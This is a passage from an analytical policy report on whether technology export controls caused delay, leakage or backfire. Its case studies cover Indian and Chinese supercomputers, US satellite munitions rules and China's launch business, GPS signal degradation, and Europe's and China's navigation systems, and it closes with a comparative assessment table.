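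The PARAM 8600 had a theoretical peak of 1.5 billion calculations a second with 64 processors. That was nine times the peak of the Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, and nearly eight times the American threshold of 1991. But parallel machines rarely come close to their peak, because it is hard to divide a problem so that the processors seldom wait for one another. C-DAC employed more than a hundred software developers, and adapting programs to the machines remained one of its main concerns. Its computers were meant for science and engineering, including weather and fluid-flow calculations.

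India soon fell behind again. In 1998 American officials believed that PARAM machines ran at about 2,000 Mtops, although India had not let them test one. American companies had been selling servers more than twice as powerful since 1995. By then C-DAC and its partners had installed more than 30 PARAM systems, some of them in Canada, France, Germany, Russia and Britain, but India did not become a serious rival. Goodman and colleagues had predicted that cheap Western servers would make such projects hard to justify financially. None of the ten fastest computers on the public ranking of 2026 is in India.

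The PARAM is therefore an example of substitution with little backfire. If India's scientists had been free to use the Cray, they would have had a supercomputer two or three years before the first PARAM, and one easier to program, but India might have trained fewer engineers to build parallel computers. An Indian team had already built a four-processor machine in 1986, so the restrictions did not start this work, though they may have sped it up. American firms lost few sales, and Intel gained a customer.

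There is no sign that the controls held back India's nuclear weapons, which it tested in 1974 and again in May 1998. The Department of Energy thought the data from the 1998 tests would let India make better use of computers of 1,000 to 4,000 Mtops, a range that included the machines India already had.

### The Intel chips refused to Tianhe-2

China began to build a computer like the Cray-1 in 1978, at a military university in Changsha now called the National University of Defense Technology. The computer, Galaxy-1, passed its tests in 1983, seven years after the first Cray-1 was delivered, and a faster successor followed in 1992. Goodman and colleagues wrote that Chinese industry could neither make competitive supercomputers nor import the ones it needed.

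Off-the-shelf processors removed much of this obstacle. The same university built Tianhe-1A with Intel and Nvidia chips and Tianhe-2 with Intel chips alone. Tianhe-2 became the fastest computer in the world in June 2013, according to the twice-yearly TOP500 ranking. It contained about 80,000 Intel processors and accelerators (extra chips that speed up calculations). A limit on the power of a single computer could have stopped it only if the limit had been low enough to cover the chips in ordinary servers.

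The US government instead restricted the buyers. In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to supply chips for certain Chinese supercomputers, and then refused the application. On 18 February 2015 it added the university and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to the Entity List. *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers* (Burt, 2015) reports that officials believed the centres' machines were being used in "nuclear explosive activities".

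The refusal came just before a planned upgrade that would have doubled Tianhe-2's theoretical peak speed from about 54 petaflops to 110, as TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China* (2015) explained. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. Some news reports compared the planned peak with the machine's existing measured speed of about 34 petaflops, which made the upgrade look like more than a tripling. The TOP500 article also reported that Intel had sold the original chips at a discount of nearly 70 percent and had hoped to make its profit on the upgrade.

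The university designed its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, to replace Intel's. The upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, first appeared in the ranking in June 2018, with a peak of about 100 petaflops and a measured speed of 61. The plan had been to finish in 2015, so the refusal seems to have delayed the upgrade by about three years. The true delay may be shorter. Burt reported that the researchers were counting on new Intel chips, and Intel released its next accelerator only in 2016. According to TOP500's article, though, the upgrade would have used the same Intel chips as before.

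The delay probably hurt China less than the figures suggest, because China was not fully using the machine it had. Sovereign Data's *High performance computing in US-China relations* (2015) reported that customers used only 34 percent of Tianhe-2's capacity in June 2014. The computer lacked software and used up to $100,000 of electricity a day. No public evidence shows whether the refusal slowed any work on nuclear weapons.

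### Did the ban produce Sunway TaihuLight?

In June 2016, sixteen months after the listing, a new Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi, took first place in the ranking. It reached 93 petaflops, nearly three times the speed of Tianhe-2, and all its main processors were Chinese. This appeared to confirm The Register's April 2015 warning that the ban would spur China's own processor industry, the kind of effect it called "blowback".

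The dates don't support this. TaihuLight's processor belonged to the Chinese ShenWei family, whose first chip appeared in 2006. A sixteen-core version followed in 2010, and in 2011 a centre in Jinan used it in Sunway BlueLight, a supercomputer that ranked 14th in the world. TaihuLight had nearly 41,000 processors, each with 260 cores. Engineers could not have designed that chip, made it in such numbers and assembled a working system in sixteen months. Even if they had known of the refusal in August 2014, they would have had less than two years.

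The ban may have helped the programme by showing officials that foreign supplies were unreliable, and it gave the university in Changsha a customer for its accelerator. But work on the accelerator was already well under way, since Chinese engineers were describing it in public in the summer of 2015. If American policy did push China to build its own supercomputers, the restrictions in force when work on Galaxy-1 began in 1978 are a more likely cause than those of 2015.

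TaihuLight was also less useful than its score suggested. The ranking uses a test called High Performance Linpack, or HPL, in which a computer solves a huge set of equations where nearly every coefficient is nonzero. Processors can do this quickly because the data they need stay in nearby memory. Many scientific programs have to fetch data scattered across memory, and a newer test, HPCG, measures how well a computer does that. On HPCG, TaihuLight scored 0.37 petaflops, or 0.3 percent of its theoretical peak. Tianhe-2, with its older Intel chips, scored 0.58 petaflops.

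TaihuLight was useful for some scientific work despite its low HPCG score. A Chinese team won the 2016 Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for supercomputer applications, with an atmospheric simulation on the machine, and another won the next year with an earthquake simulation. Both teams had to rewrite their programs extensively to suit its unusual processor. The Chinese-made chip gave China a record speed but made the machine harder to use for ordinary scientific work.

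### Later listings and purchases of ordinary chips

In June 2019, the Commerce Department listed the supercomputer maker Sugon, three companies connected with its processors, and a computing institute in Wuxi. Sugon's chips came from a joint venture that had licensed a design from the American company AMD. After the listing, AMD gave the venture no newer technology.

In April 2021 the department added seven more organisations, including the centre that designed TaihuLight's processor, the chip company Phytium, and the national supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou. Phytium designed processors but relied on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, to manufacture them. TSMC reportedly stopped accepting new orders from Phytium soon after the listing. Chinese designers then had to depend on domestic factories, which were several years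 behind.

Sugon's experience suggests that these measures had some effect. It was one of three Chinese groups that had built prototypes for an exascale computer, which can do a billion billion calculations a second. By 2021 outside specialists believed that the other two, which used Chinese-designed processors, had finished their machines. Sugon, which depended on a licensed American design, had not. This dependence made it easier to stop, although it may have had other problems as well.

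An institute on the Entity List could still buy a few ordinary chips. In January 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons and had been on the list since 1997, had acquired Intel and Nvidia chips at least a dozen times since 2020. Many were standard products that anyone in China could buy from a dealer.

The academy's purchases do not show that the 2015 listing was useless, because a few laboratory servers need far fewer chips than Tianhe-2 did. The Register had suggested that a shell company could easily buy the Intel chips that the university had been refused. As far as anyone knows, though, the university never got enough of them for its upgrade and waited for the Chinese accelerator. However, the chips that leaked through dealers may have been enough for weapons research, which was the government's reason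 for the controls.

### China's absence from the ranking and LineShine

China used to publicize its supercomputers, and in late 2019 it had more than 200 of the 500 systems in the TOP500 ranking, well ahead of the United States. TechSpot (2026) reports that China stopped submitting its most capable systems in 2023 as relations with the United States worsened. The most important ones had been missing for longer. A Chinese team won the 2021 Gordon Bell Prize for work on a new Sunway supercomputer that never appeared in the ranking. Specialists believed it was an exascale machine, which would mean China reached that speed before the United States publicly did in 2022.

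Sovereign Data predicted in 2015 that cutting ties between American and Chinese computer makers would make both countries' work less visible. The secrecy makes the listings of 2019 and 2021 hard to judge. If China had exascale computers by 2021, the earlier controls did not keep it from reaching the highest speeds, but outsiders cannot say how many such machines it built or how well they worked.

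In June 2026 China returned to first place with a computer called LineShine. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives its measured speed as 2,198 petaflops, more than 20 percent above that of El Capitan, the American machine it displaced. LineShine is at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, one of the centres the Commerce Department had listed five years earlier. TOP500 (2026) announced in November that LineShine was still first and that China had reported no other large system.

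LineShine does better than TaihuLight on HPCG, the test that resembles scientific work. The table lists scores for recent and former leaders, and its last column compares each HPCG score with the machine's theoretical peak, using mostly figures that TOP500 (2026) published in June.

| Machine | First ranked No. 1 | HPL, petaflops | HPCG, petaflops | HPCG as share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-2 (China, Intel chips) | 2013 | 34 | 0.58 | 1.1% |
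| Sunway TaihuLight (China, Chinese chips) | 2016 | 93 | 0.37 | 0.3% |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 2020 | 442 | 16.0 | 3.0% |
| El Capitan (United States) | 2024 | 1,809 | 17.4 | 0.6% |
| LineShine (China, Chinese-designed chips) | 2026 | 2,198 | 22.0 | 0.8% |

LineShine also leads on HPCG, so its position does not depend on one favorable test. It is somewhat less efficient than El Capitan, performing about 52 billion calculations a second per watt compared with 61 billion. On a third test, which uses the less precise arithmetic common in AI, it came fourth and scored less than half as much as El Capitan. Experts said in a Reuters story carried by The Express Tribune (2026) that the ranking does not show that China has the fastest computer for AI. The chips most used for AI have been under separate American controls since 2022.

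The machine is not wholly Chinese in origin. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) describes a custom Chinese processor that uses the instruction set of Arm, a British company. Dongarra, an American computer scientist who helps compile the ranking, dates the start of hardware development to 2023, two years after the centre's listing and one year after the United States tightened its controls on chips for Chinese supercomputers.

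The builders have not disclosed which factory made the processors or by what process. If a Chinese factory made them, the loss of foreign manufacturing delayed China in building the fastest publicly ranked computer by at most about five years. Outsiders also don't know what the chips cost, how many the factory discarded as defective, or whether China could afford to build many more of these computers.

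## Communications satellites and satellite navigation

In March 1999 the United States put commercial satellites under its munitions rules to keep rocket know-how from China. The move hindered Chinese rockets more than critics of export controls claim. They often cite it as a control that hardly affected China and drove customers in friendly countries to European makers. The American losses were real, though probably smaller than the best-known figures suggest.

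### American satellites on Chinese rockets

In 1988 President Reagan agreed to let China launch American-built satellites because demand for launches was growing. The satellites often belonged to non-Chinese owners, including an early Australian customer, but sending a satellite to a Chinese launch site counts as an export, so each one needed an American licence. After the Chinese government's crackdown in Tiananmen Square in 1989, Congress suspended these exports but let the President waive the ban case by case. Presidents Bush and Clinton issued 13 waivers for 20 satellite projects, according to *China* (2003), a Congressional Research Service chronology.

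Officials worried mainly about the rockets. China had developed its Long March launchers from long-range missiles. The CIA compared eleven kinds of technology and found that six were the same in launchers and missiles, four were similar, and only the warhead was unique to missiles. An American engineer who made Chinese launches more reliable might therefore make Chinese missiles more reliable too.

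On 15 February 1996 a Long March rocket carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the Californian company Loral, tipped over at lift-off and hit a hillside 22 seconds later. Chinese officials reported six deaths, but other estimates are as high as about 100. It was China's third failure with an American-built satellite in just over three years, and an insurance broker insisted on an outside review before insurers would cover more launches. A Loral executive chaired the review committee, which included engineers from Loral, its rival Hughes and European companies.

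The Chinese engineers had blamed one part of the rocket's guidance unit, but the reviewers replied that this did not explain the flight data and suggested testing for two other faults. Tests then ruled out the original explanation and pointed to one of the new ones. In May 1996 the committee's secretary faxed its report to China before anyone in the US government had seen it. A Defense Department analyst learned of it from a trade newspaper.

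American officials disagreed about the harm. A Defense Department office concluded in 1997 that the help had damaged national security, while the admiral commanding US forces in the Pacific thought it had improved Chinese missiles "only incrementally". The Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence that American technology had reached the long-range missiles China then had in service. The committee thought help from other countries had probably mattered more, but expected the information to improve future missiles. In a 1998 review, several agencies were most concerned that Chinese engineers had seen how Western companies diagnose failures, a skill that applies to any rocket. China reported 27 successful launches in a row between October 1996 and the end of 2002, though nobody has shown how much the reviewers contributed.

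The affair became public in April 1998, when the *New York Times* reported a criminal investigation of Loral and Hughes. In June the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to look into it. Congress passed the new law before the committee had finished, although accounts of the episode tend to present the Cox report as the law's cause. President Clinton signed the law on 17 October 1998, ten weeks before the committee approved its classified report. Commercial satellites moved from the Commerce Department's list to the State Department's munitions list on 15 March 1999, and the public version of the report appeared that May.

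The law only partly addressed the failures that prompted it. The Space Review's *A short history of export control policy* (2006) explains that satellites were classed as munitions until 1992, when the State Department handed some of them to Commerce, and that President Clinton transferred the rest in 1996. But Intelsat 708 had gone to China under State Department licences, and the committee sent its report months before the transfer was complete. An earlier crash, in 1995, was a better argument for stricter licensing, because a single Commerce official then let Hughes send its analysis to China without consulting the State or Defense departments. Another section of the law addressed this gap directly by requiring a licence for any investigation of a failed launch. Loral later settled with the State Department for $20 million, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business,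 settled for $32 million.

### Satellites without American parts

Although Congress was worried about China, the munitions rules applied to sales everywhere. An American satellite maker now needed State Department approval to discuss technical details with a foreign customer, to brief the insurers, who were mostly in London, and to ship the satellite to a foreign launch site. European companies needed American approval too, because their satellites contained American parts and the munitions rules have no exemption for products with up to 25 percent American content.

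In 2002 the French company Alcatel adopted a policy of building communications satellites without parts covered by the American munitions rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The industry called these satellites "ITAR-free". According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* (2009), a Chinese rocket launched the first one on 12 April 2005, and Alcatel won two large Chinese contracts that year. The European aerospace group EADS developed a satellite motor free of American controls, and two British suppliers of propulsion equipment advertised their products as free of them too.

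Some customers switched to European makers even though they had no plans to use Chinese rockets. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* (2001) quotes the head of Intelsat, a satellite operator based in the United States, who was ready to pay slightly more for a foreign satellite because American makers could not give him basic information early in the bidding. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* (2006) reports that Telesat Canada and Arabsat chose the European maker Astrium largely to avoid American licensing. These cases are better evidence than manufacturers' complaints, because a buyer who pays more or leaves a long-standing supplier gives something up. Intelsat ordered from Loral again in 2004, though, as part of a deal to buy some of Loral's satellites.

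The European alternative was less independent of American suppliers than it looked. *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner 2020), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a State Department investigation of the Spacebus 4000, the most profitable of these satellites. The Spacebus had contained American parts all along, which suppliers such as Aeroflex of New York had exported without the required licences. Some of the apparent substitution was therefore controlled American components reaching Chinese launch sites inside French satellites. By 2013 the manufacturer, by then called Thales Alenia Space, had dropped the product line.

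### How much business American makers lost

American satellite makers lost ground after 1999, but estimates of how much depend on the years covered and what researchers counted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) repeats the best-known figures, which come from a 2007 study by the Commerce Department and the Air Force.

| Source | What it counts | Earlier US share | Later US share |
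|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department and Air Force study | Revenue from satellite manufacturing worldwide | 63% (1996–1998) | 41% (2002–2005) |
| Satellite industry study of 2001 | Orders for commercial geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator | 76% (1997) | 45% (2000) |
| The Space Review | Commercial communications satellites | 83% (average before 1999) | 50% (after 1999) |
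| Hoffner | Revenue from satellite manufacturing worldwide | Close to its pre-1999 level (2009) | 69% (2013) |

The Satellite Industry Association, which wanted Congress to reverse the law, produced the industry study with a research firm. A state agency in California, where most of the large American makers were located, paid for it. The study's sponsor conceded that the rules could not account for all of the loss. The figures are also based on few orders. American makers won 19 in 1997 and 13 in 2000, while European makers won 16 in 2000. If three of those European orders had gone to American makers, the American share that year would have been 55 percent instead of 45.

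Estimates of lost sales rely on what companies say they would have won. Companies in the 2007 study put their losses at an average of $588 million a year from 2003 to 2006. That was about 17 percent of their foreign sales but only about 1 percent of all US space revenue, according to Hoffner.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2014 survey was much larger, with answers from 3,780 companies, universities and other organisations, which by law had to respond. Of these, 995 had used the export control system to sell space products or services abroad between 2009 and 2012, and 35 percent of those reported losing sales to foreign competitors because of the controls. Their estimates add up to between $988 million and $2 billion over the four years, or about $250 million to $500 million a year. Two organisations reported losses of more than $100 million each, while 226 reported less than $2 million.

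The survey also listed eight possible harms. The most common, reported by 336 organisations, was avoiding exports that fell under the munitions rules. The controls had led foreign companies to stop buying American parts or design products without them, according to 257 organisations, and 223 said the controls had encouraged foreign companies to offer ITAR-free products. One company refused to sell magnets to a Canadian satellite supplier because it could not tell whether they needed a licence. Another called itself "the supplier of last choice" for customers in allied countries.

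These answers show that the rules deterred trade with allies, which Congress had not intended. They are weaker evidence of how much was lost, since a company can easily blame licensing for a sale it would have lost on price anyway, and the questionnaire asked only about harm. The Bureau also had an interest in the result, because it was about to take over most of the licences from the State Department. The 223 organisations that mentioned ITAR-free products were 6 percent of those surveyed.

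### Other reasons for the lost share

The market collapsed soon after the rules changed. Two satellite telephone companies, Iridium and Globalstar, went bankrupt, and a third venture, Teledesic, cancelled its plans. Commercial launches worldwide fell from 35 in 2000 to 16 in 2001. Mahon (2008), in *The International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, a student paper for the US Army War College, blames the munitions rules for the decline of Boeing's satellite business, whose deliveries fell from 11 satellites in 2000 to five in 2003. But the paper also reports that commercial satellite production fell from 25 a year in the late 1990s to as few as ten in 2003, a drop of about 60 percent, compared with 55 percent for Boeing.

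A slump lowers one country's market share only if it hits that country's customers harder. That is plausible here, because the failed ventures were mostly American. The State Department also blamed growing competition and technical faults in American satellites. Boeing's new 702 model, for example, lost power in orbit faster than planned because of a flaw in its solar panels. European makers also had a price advantage in 2000, when the euro fell below 90 US cents. Governments part-owned many satellite operators and often bought for political reasons. The French government also part-owned Alcatel.

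Hoffner objects to the years the studies compare. Companies record revenue when a satellite launches, often three years or more after the order. Much of the revenue from 1996 to 1998 therefore came from satellites ordered in the early 1990s, when, he writes, they were still controlled as munitions. American makers would then have won their 63 percent under much the same rules that supposedly cost them the market. The objection is sound but overstated, because control of some satellites had already moved to the Commerce Department in 1992, and officials may have applied the same rules more strictly after a scandal.

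The delay in recording revenue also affects claims about Alcatel. The Space Review calls it the greatest beneficiary of American policy because its market share rose from about 10 percent in 1998 to over 20 percent in 2004. The first satellite without American parts launched in 2005, so such satellites could account for some of that growth only if the figure counts orders rather than revenue.

Hoffner's other main argument is that the American share recovered to 69 percent in 2013, while satellites were still classified as munitions. This shows that the rules did not cause lasting decline, but not that they were harmless, because the share might have been higher without them, as he accepts. He also does not separate commercial satellites from those built for the US government, whose orders do not depend on export rules. He claims that European and Chinese navigation satellites prove that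 both industries were advancing anyway, but a wrong date weakens this argument. He dates Europe's first test launches to 2002, and the first was in December 2005.

The critics' examples allow a rough estimate of the rules' effect. The Space Review counts at least six satellites that Chinese operators ordered elsewhere after 1999 and three to six other contracts for which American makers did not seriously compete. The satellites that Arabsat, Telesat and Intelsat bought from Astrium add about four. That makes 13 to 16 orders in some six years, or two to three a year, which is about ten percentage points in a market of 20 to 30 orders a year. Even if American makers would have won all of them, the rules would explain about a third of the fall from 83 to 50 percent.

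### The reform of 2013 and 2014

In early 2013 Congress restored the President's power to take satellites off the munitions list, and the new rules took effect in November 2014. Commercial communications satellites, less powerful observation satellites and most of their parts returned to Commerce Department control. Military and intelligence satellites and 16 critical technologies stayed on the munitions list. Many sales to NATO members and other close allies no longer needed individual licences, and this exception covered 13 of the 20 countries where the surveyed companies had the most space customers.

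Congress allowed the change on condition that the embargo on China remained. Officials must refuse applications to send these items to China, and the ban still covers any American part, even inside a foreign satellite and, in the words of one of the officials who ran the reform, "regardless of significance". Hoffner argues that this condition, along with shrinking defence budgets and a growing commercial market, explains the reform better than competition from Europe does. The United States could have distinguished between China and American allies in the same way in 1999, and most of the complaints in the 2014 survey concern trade that the later rules made easier.

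### What the control did to China

Chinese rockets disappeared from the Western launch market at about the time the rules changed. China carried out four commercial launches in 1998, one in 1999 and none from 2000 to 2002. The 1999 law was one of several causes. Intelsat had ended its launch contract with China in March 1996, right after the crash. Chinese rockets had carried out seven of the 21 launches that put up Iridium's satellites between 1997 and 1999, but that work was finished. In February 1999, before the new rules took effect, the Clinton administration refused Hughes a licence for a $450 million project. From September 2001, separate sanctions over China's missile sales to Pakistan also blocked satellite exports.

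These restrictions did not stop all sales of American satellites to companies with Chinese owners, although The Space Review implies that they did. Hong Kong operators partly owned by Chinese state companies ordered one satellite from Hughes in 2000 and one from Loral in 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service. Both customers got their satellites, but China lost the launches. The Hughes satellite went up from Florida in 2003, and the operator moved the Loral one to Sea Launch, a company based in California.

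In 2005, satellites built without American parts reopened the Western market slightly to Chinese rockets. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences reported that China was asking up to 40 percent less than its Western competitors for a launch. Eutelsat, a large European operator, booked one, and a Chinese rocket launched its satellite in 2011. The opening ended when Thales Alenia Space stopped offering satellites without American parts. The control therefore kept China out of most of the Western market from 1999 on, apart from a limited revival between 2005 and about 2012. It lasted because almost every satellite maker in the world used some American components. In recent years, SpaceX's cheap, reusable rockets would probably have taken much of the business anyway.

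It is harder to show that the control slowed Chinese space technology. China's space academy had hoped to sell satellites of world standard by 2000. The first satellite of its first modern model, the DFH-4, failed soon after launch in 2006, and one built for Nigeria and launched in 2007 stopped working the next year. China was at least seven years behind its own plan, but the plan may have been too optimistic, and Chinese operators could buy from Europe in the meantime. Without the control, some of them might have kept buying from Hughes, which would have left the DFH-4 with fewer customers at home.

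Any delay to Chinese rocketry is hard to find. China sent its first astronaut into orbit in 2003 and in 2018 launched more rockets than any other country. It lost revenue and practice when it lost commercial launches, but the government paid for most of its launches. The control did stop American engineers from reviewing China's failed launches, and those reviews had prompted the original complaint. It is not publicly known whether this made Chinese missiles less reliable than they would have been.

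### Degraded GPS signals

The United States can control GPS, its satellite navigation system, more directly than it can control a satellite it has sold, because users receive only a radio signal. A GPS receiver works out its position from how long signals from at least four satellites take to arrive. The armed forces have an encrypted signal. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised civilians free use of an open signal.

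The open GPS signal was more accurate than planners had expected, and the Pentagon feared that enemies would use it to guide weapons. From 1990 the Pentagon deliberately added errors to the signal, mainly by making the satellites' clocks appear slightly fast or slow. This policy, called Selective Availability, limited civilian accuracy to about 100 metres, compared with about 20 without it. During the Gulf War of 1991 the Pentagon switched the errors off because it had too few military receivers and its troops were using civilian ones.

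Civilian users found a way to remove most of the error. A station at a precisely surveyed point can compare its true distance from each satellite with the distance that the signal implies. If a satellite appears 60 metres too far away, every ship nearby will have about the same error. The station broadcasts the error, and the ships' receivers subtract it. This method, called differential GPS, also removes natural errors, so it could give better positions than the undegraded signal. In the 1990s the US Coast Guard built a network of these stations so that ships could correct the errors that the Pentagon was adding.

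President Clinton ended the deliberate degradation of the civilian GPS signal on 1 May 2000. By then, anyone with modest equipment could correct most of the error, and the armed forces had shown that they could block the signal over a chosen region instead. The policy may have delayed a poorly equipped enemy, but there is no public estimate of how often it did.

### Why Europe and China built their own systems

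Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, argue that the possibility of losing GPS was enough to make allies and rivals build alternatives, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. They compare this to the temporary withdrawal of AI models from foreign users in June 2026. They include Russia's GLONASS among the alternatives. But Europe and China are better tests of their argument, because the Soviet Union began GLONASS in the 1970s for its own forces, long before the United States degraded GPS signals.

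| System | Start | First satellite | Service | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo (European Union) | Proposed in 1999, approved in 2002 | December 2005 | First services in December 2016 | €10 billion by 2016, about three times the early estimate |
| BeiDou (China) | 1994 | October 2000 | Asia-Pacific in 2012, worldwide in 2020 | $10 billion, according to press estimates |

European ministers approved Galileo in 2002, over American objections. The United States had already stopped degrading civilian GPS signals in 2000, which suggests that accuracy was not Europe's main aim. Europe may have feared being denied access, since the US armed forces still controlled GPS and offered civilian users, such as airlines, no binding guarantee of service. Prestige and industrial policy mattered too. The French president, Jacques Chirac, warned that without such projects Europe would become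 a vassal of the United States, and the European Commission promised jobs and a share of a growing market.

The commercial motive for Galileo turned out to be weak. Private companies were supposed to pay for much of it, but they could not see how to earn money from a service that GPS offered free, and negotiations collapsed in 2007. European governments then paid the whole cost, so they evidently valued independence for its own sake. Military need mattered less, because several member states insisted on a civilian system, although Galileo does have an encrypted service for governments.

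China's motive was more military. Its armed forces wanted to guide missiles and coordinate units without relying on signals from the United States, their most likely opponent in a war over Taiwan. The BeiDou project started in 1994, two years before the Taiwan Strait crisis that, according to a popular Chinese account, inspired it. In that account, the army lost track of its missiles during the crisis because the GPS signal failed. The crisis may have made the project more urgent. China would almost certainly have built its own system even if the United States had never degraded the civilian signal, because no promise about peacetime accuracy could guarantee access in wartime.

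China was willing to share a foreign system for civilian purposes. In 2003 it pledged about €200 million to Galileo, but Europe gave China little say in the project and excluded it from the encrypted service. China began expanding BeiDou in 2004 and later competed with Galileo for radio frequencies.

Galileo and BeiDou reduced American leverage. An adversary who loses GPS can now use either one, so the United States would have to jam several systems to deny it satellite navigation. In 2004 the United States persuaded the European Union to place Galileo's signals where American forces could jam them without disrupting their own military GPS signal. Civilian users have gained because most new phones combine several systems to get better positions. In September 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal. European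 ministers still agreed to pay for Galileo two months later.

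## Which features went with delay, leakage and backfire

Most of the five cases combined some delay with leakage or substitution, and none was a plain success or failure. In the table, "strong" means there is good evidence that the effect was large, "weak" means the effect was small or has little evidence behind it, and "disputed" means the evidence conflicts or researchers disagree. These ratings are judgements, and someone else could reasonably change several of them.

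| Case | What the government controlled | Delay | Leakage | Substitution | Cost to the controlling country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bloc embargo, 1949–1994 | Chips, computers, machine tools, know-how | Disputed: probably most in chipmaking | Strong: spies and middlemen | Strong: home-made copies, years behind | Disputed: clear quarrels with allies, uncertain lost sales |
| Uranium centrifuges, from 1954 | Machines, parts, plans | Disputed: real for Libya, little for industrial states | Strong: the theft from Urenco | Strong: many countries built their own | Weak |
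| Encryption, 1990s | Software with long keys | Strong: about four years for ordinary foreign users | Strong: free programs spread online | Disputed: many foreign products, unknown sales | Disputed: unknown lost sales, lasting security flaws |
| Supercomputers, from 1984 | Whole machines, later chips for named buyers | Strong until the mid-1990s, then weak apart from Tianhe-2 | Weak: small numbers of machines and chips | Strong: Indian and Chinese machines | Weak |
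| Communications satellites, 1999–2014 | Satellites and their parts, for all countries | Disputed: China lost launch orders, but its rockets show no clear delay | Weak: American parts inside French satellites | Weak: satellites without American parts sold only briefly | Strong: lost orders from friendly countries |

GPS is not in the table because the United States broadcast a worse signal instead of restricting an export.

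Controls could cause delay even when the technology leaked. Anyone could download PGP, yet most foreign users of American browsers waited years for strong encryption. The harm to the controlling country was clearest for satellites, where the rules covered sales to friendly countries as well as to the target.

### The technology

The number of sellers and units that officials must watch predicts leakage better than whether an item is physical. Hardware can be easier to control than software because a government can count physical goods and stop them at a border, while anyone who has a copy of a program can make another. The supercomputers of the 1980s and PGP fit this pattern, but web browsers and Intel's ordinary chips do not. Limits on browsers held for years because a few large companies supplied most of them, and a listed Chinese weapons laboratory still obtained some Intel chips. The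 National Academies' 1991 list of what makes an item controllable, as Gallagher and colleagues summarise it, includes whether the item is hardware or software, but also whether officials can trace it and whether it has become a mass-produced commodity.

A lack of tacit knowledge slows a target even when it has the plans or a sample. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that weapons have become harder to imitate because they have grown more complex, despite globalisation and cyber-espionage. Imperial Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, while China has struggled to bring its fighters up to the American standard. The Soviet chip industry and Pakistan's stolen centrifuge design fit this account. Even James Lewis, one of the best-known critics of export controls, counts controls on the designs of military jet engine parts among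 the few successes. In an article for CEPA, a policy institute, he explains that these controls covered the know-how for making the parts as much as the parts themselves.

But know-how can travel with people, as it did with Gernot Zippe. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, whose work Gallagher and colleagues summarise, found that Western analysts underestimated how much Soviet missile engineers had learned from German experts after the war. The analysts also exaggerated the Soviets' difficulties with precision ball bearings, and overlooked that Soviet designers had chosen a guidance method that needed less computing power. A target country can sometimes avoid the need for a skill it lacks by choosing another design. If MacKenzie is right, the American ball-bearing machines that the Nixon administration approved for export mattered less than its critics believed.

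The effect of rapid technical progress on a control depends on what the target needs. Such progress left the Soviets' copied chips out of date, but it helps a weapons laboratory that needs only a fixed amount of computing power. Suppose a calculation needs a computer eight times as fast as any that dealers sell freely. If the speed of freely sold computers doubles every 18 months, they will be fast enough after three doublings, so the control can delay the laboratory by at most four and a half years. If speed doubles every three years, the control can delay it by up to nine years.

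A slow frontier does not protect a control either. On Kemp's account, ordinary industry simply caught up with the centrifuge.

### The target and its customers

A target with few engineers gains little from what leaks to it. *Hit It with Your Best Shot* (Kilcrease, 2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security, assesses 20 American campaigns of economic pressure against 11 criteria and rates the Cold War controls "mixed". Kilcrease suggests that the "saving grace" of a leaky embargo may have been the Soviet Union's failure to absorb Western technology and then overtake it. Libya fits this pattern too, though a weak target may be late even without controls. Controls have also delayed capable targets, such as China, which had to wait to upgrade its Tianhe-2 supercomputer.

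*A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (Goswami 2026), a study for the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, sorts target countries by their research capacity and by whether other countries will help them. Pakistan's weapons programmes had foreign partners but little capacity. North Korea's chip industry has neither and is decades behind. In nuclear technology, India had the capacity but few partners, and it needed decades to master the whole fuel cycle. In space technology, it had the capacity and could get selective help from Russia, and it became a competitive seller of satellite launches.

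India had successfully tested a launcher before supplier countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987, as Gallagher and colleagues note. Denial therefore did not start India's space programme, though it may have sped it up. Gallagher and colleagues think the regime spurred the programme on, and Goswami treats the programme as a product of denial.

In other supposed backfires, too, the rival's effort began before the control that is said to have caused it. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), a defence of controls by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) in Washington, points out that China's leaders had made technological self-reliance their policy before the United States restricted chips. Gallagher and colleagues describe the American attempt to keep nuclear secrets after the Second World War as a backfire that motivated other countries to build bombs. The Soviet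 test of 1949 is a poor example, because the Soviet programme began during the war. Britain is a better one. It had been a partner in the wartime project, but an American law of 1946 shut it out, and it tested its own bomb in 1952. The refusal probably did strengthen Britain's resolve, since it could no longer rely on American help.

When a technology has a large civilian market, officials must check more lawful buyers, a control puts more sales at risk, and substitutes are more profitable. Centrifuges have few civilian buyers, and controlling them cost the suppliers little. Encryption had a huge market, and companies complained loudly, but the size of the market also helped the control to work because companies preferred to sell one weak version everywhere. American satellite makers lost business even though their market was small, because the rule covered customers in friendly countries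 who could buy from Europe.

### The suppliers and the scope of the rule

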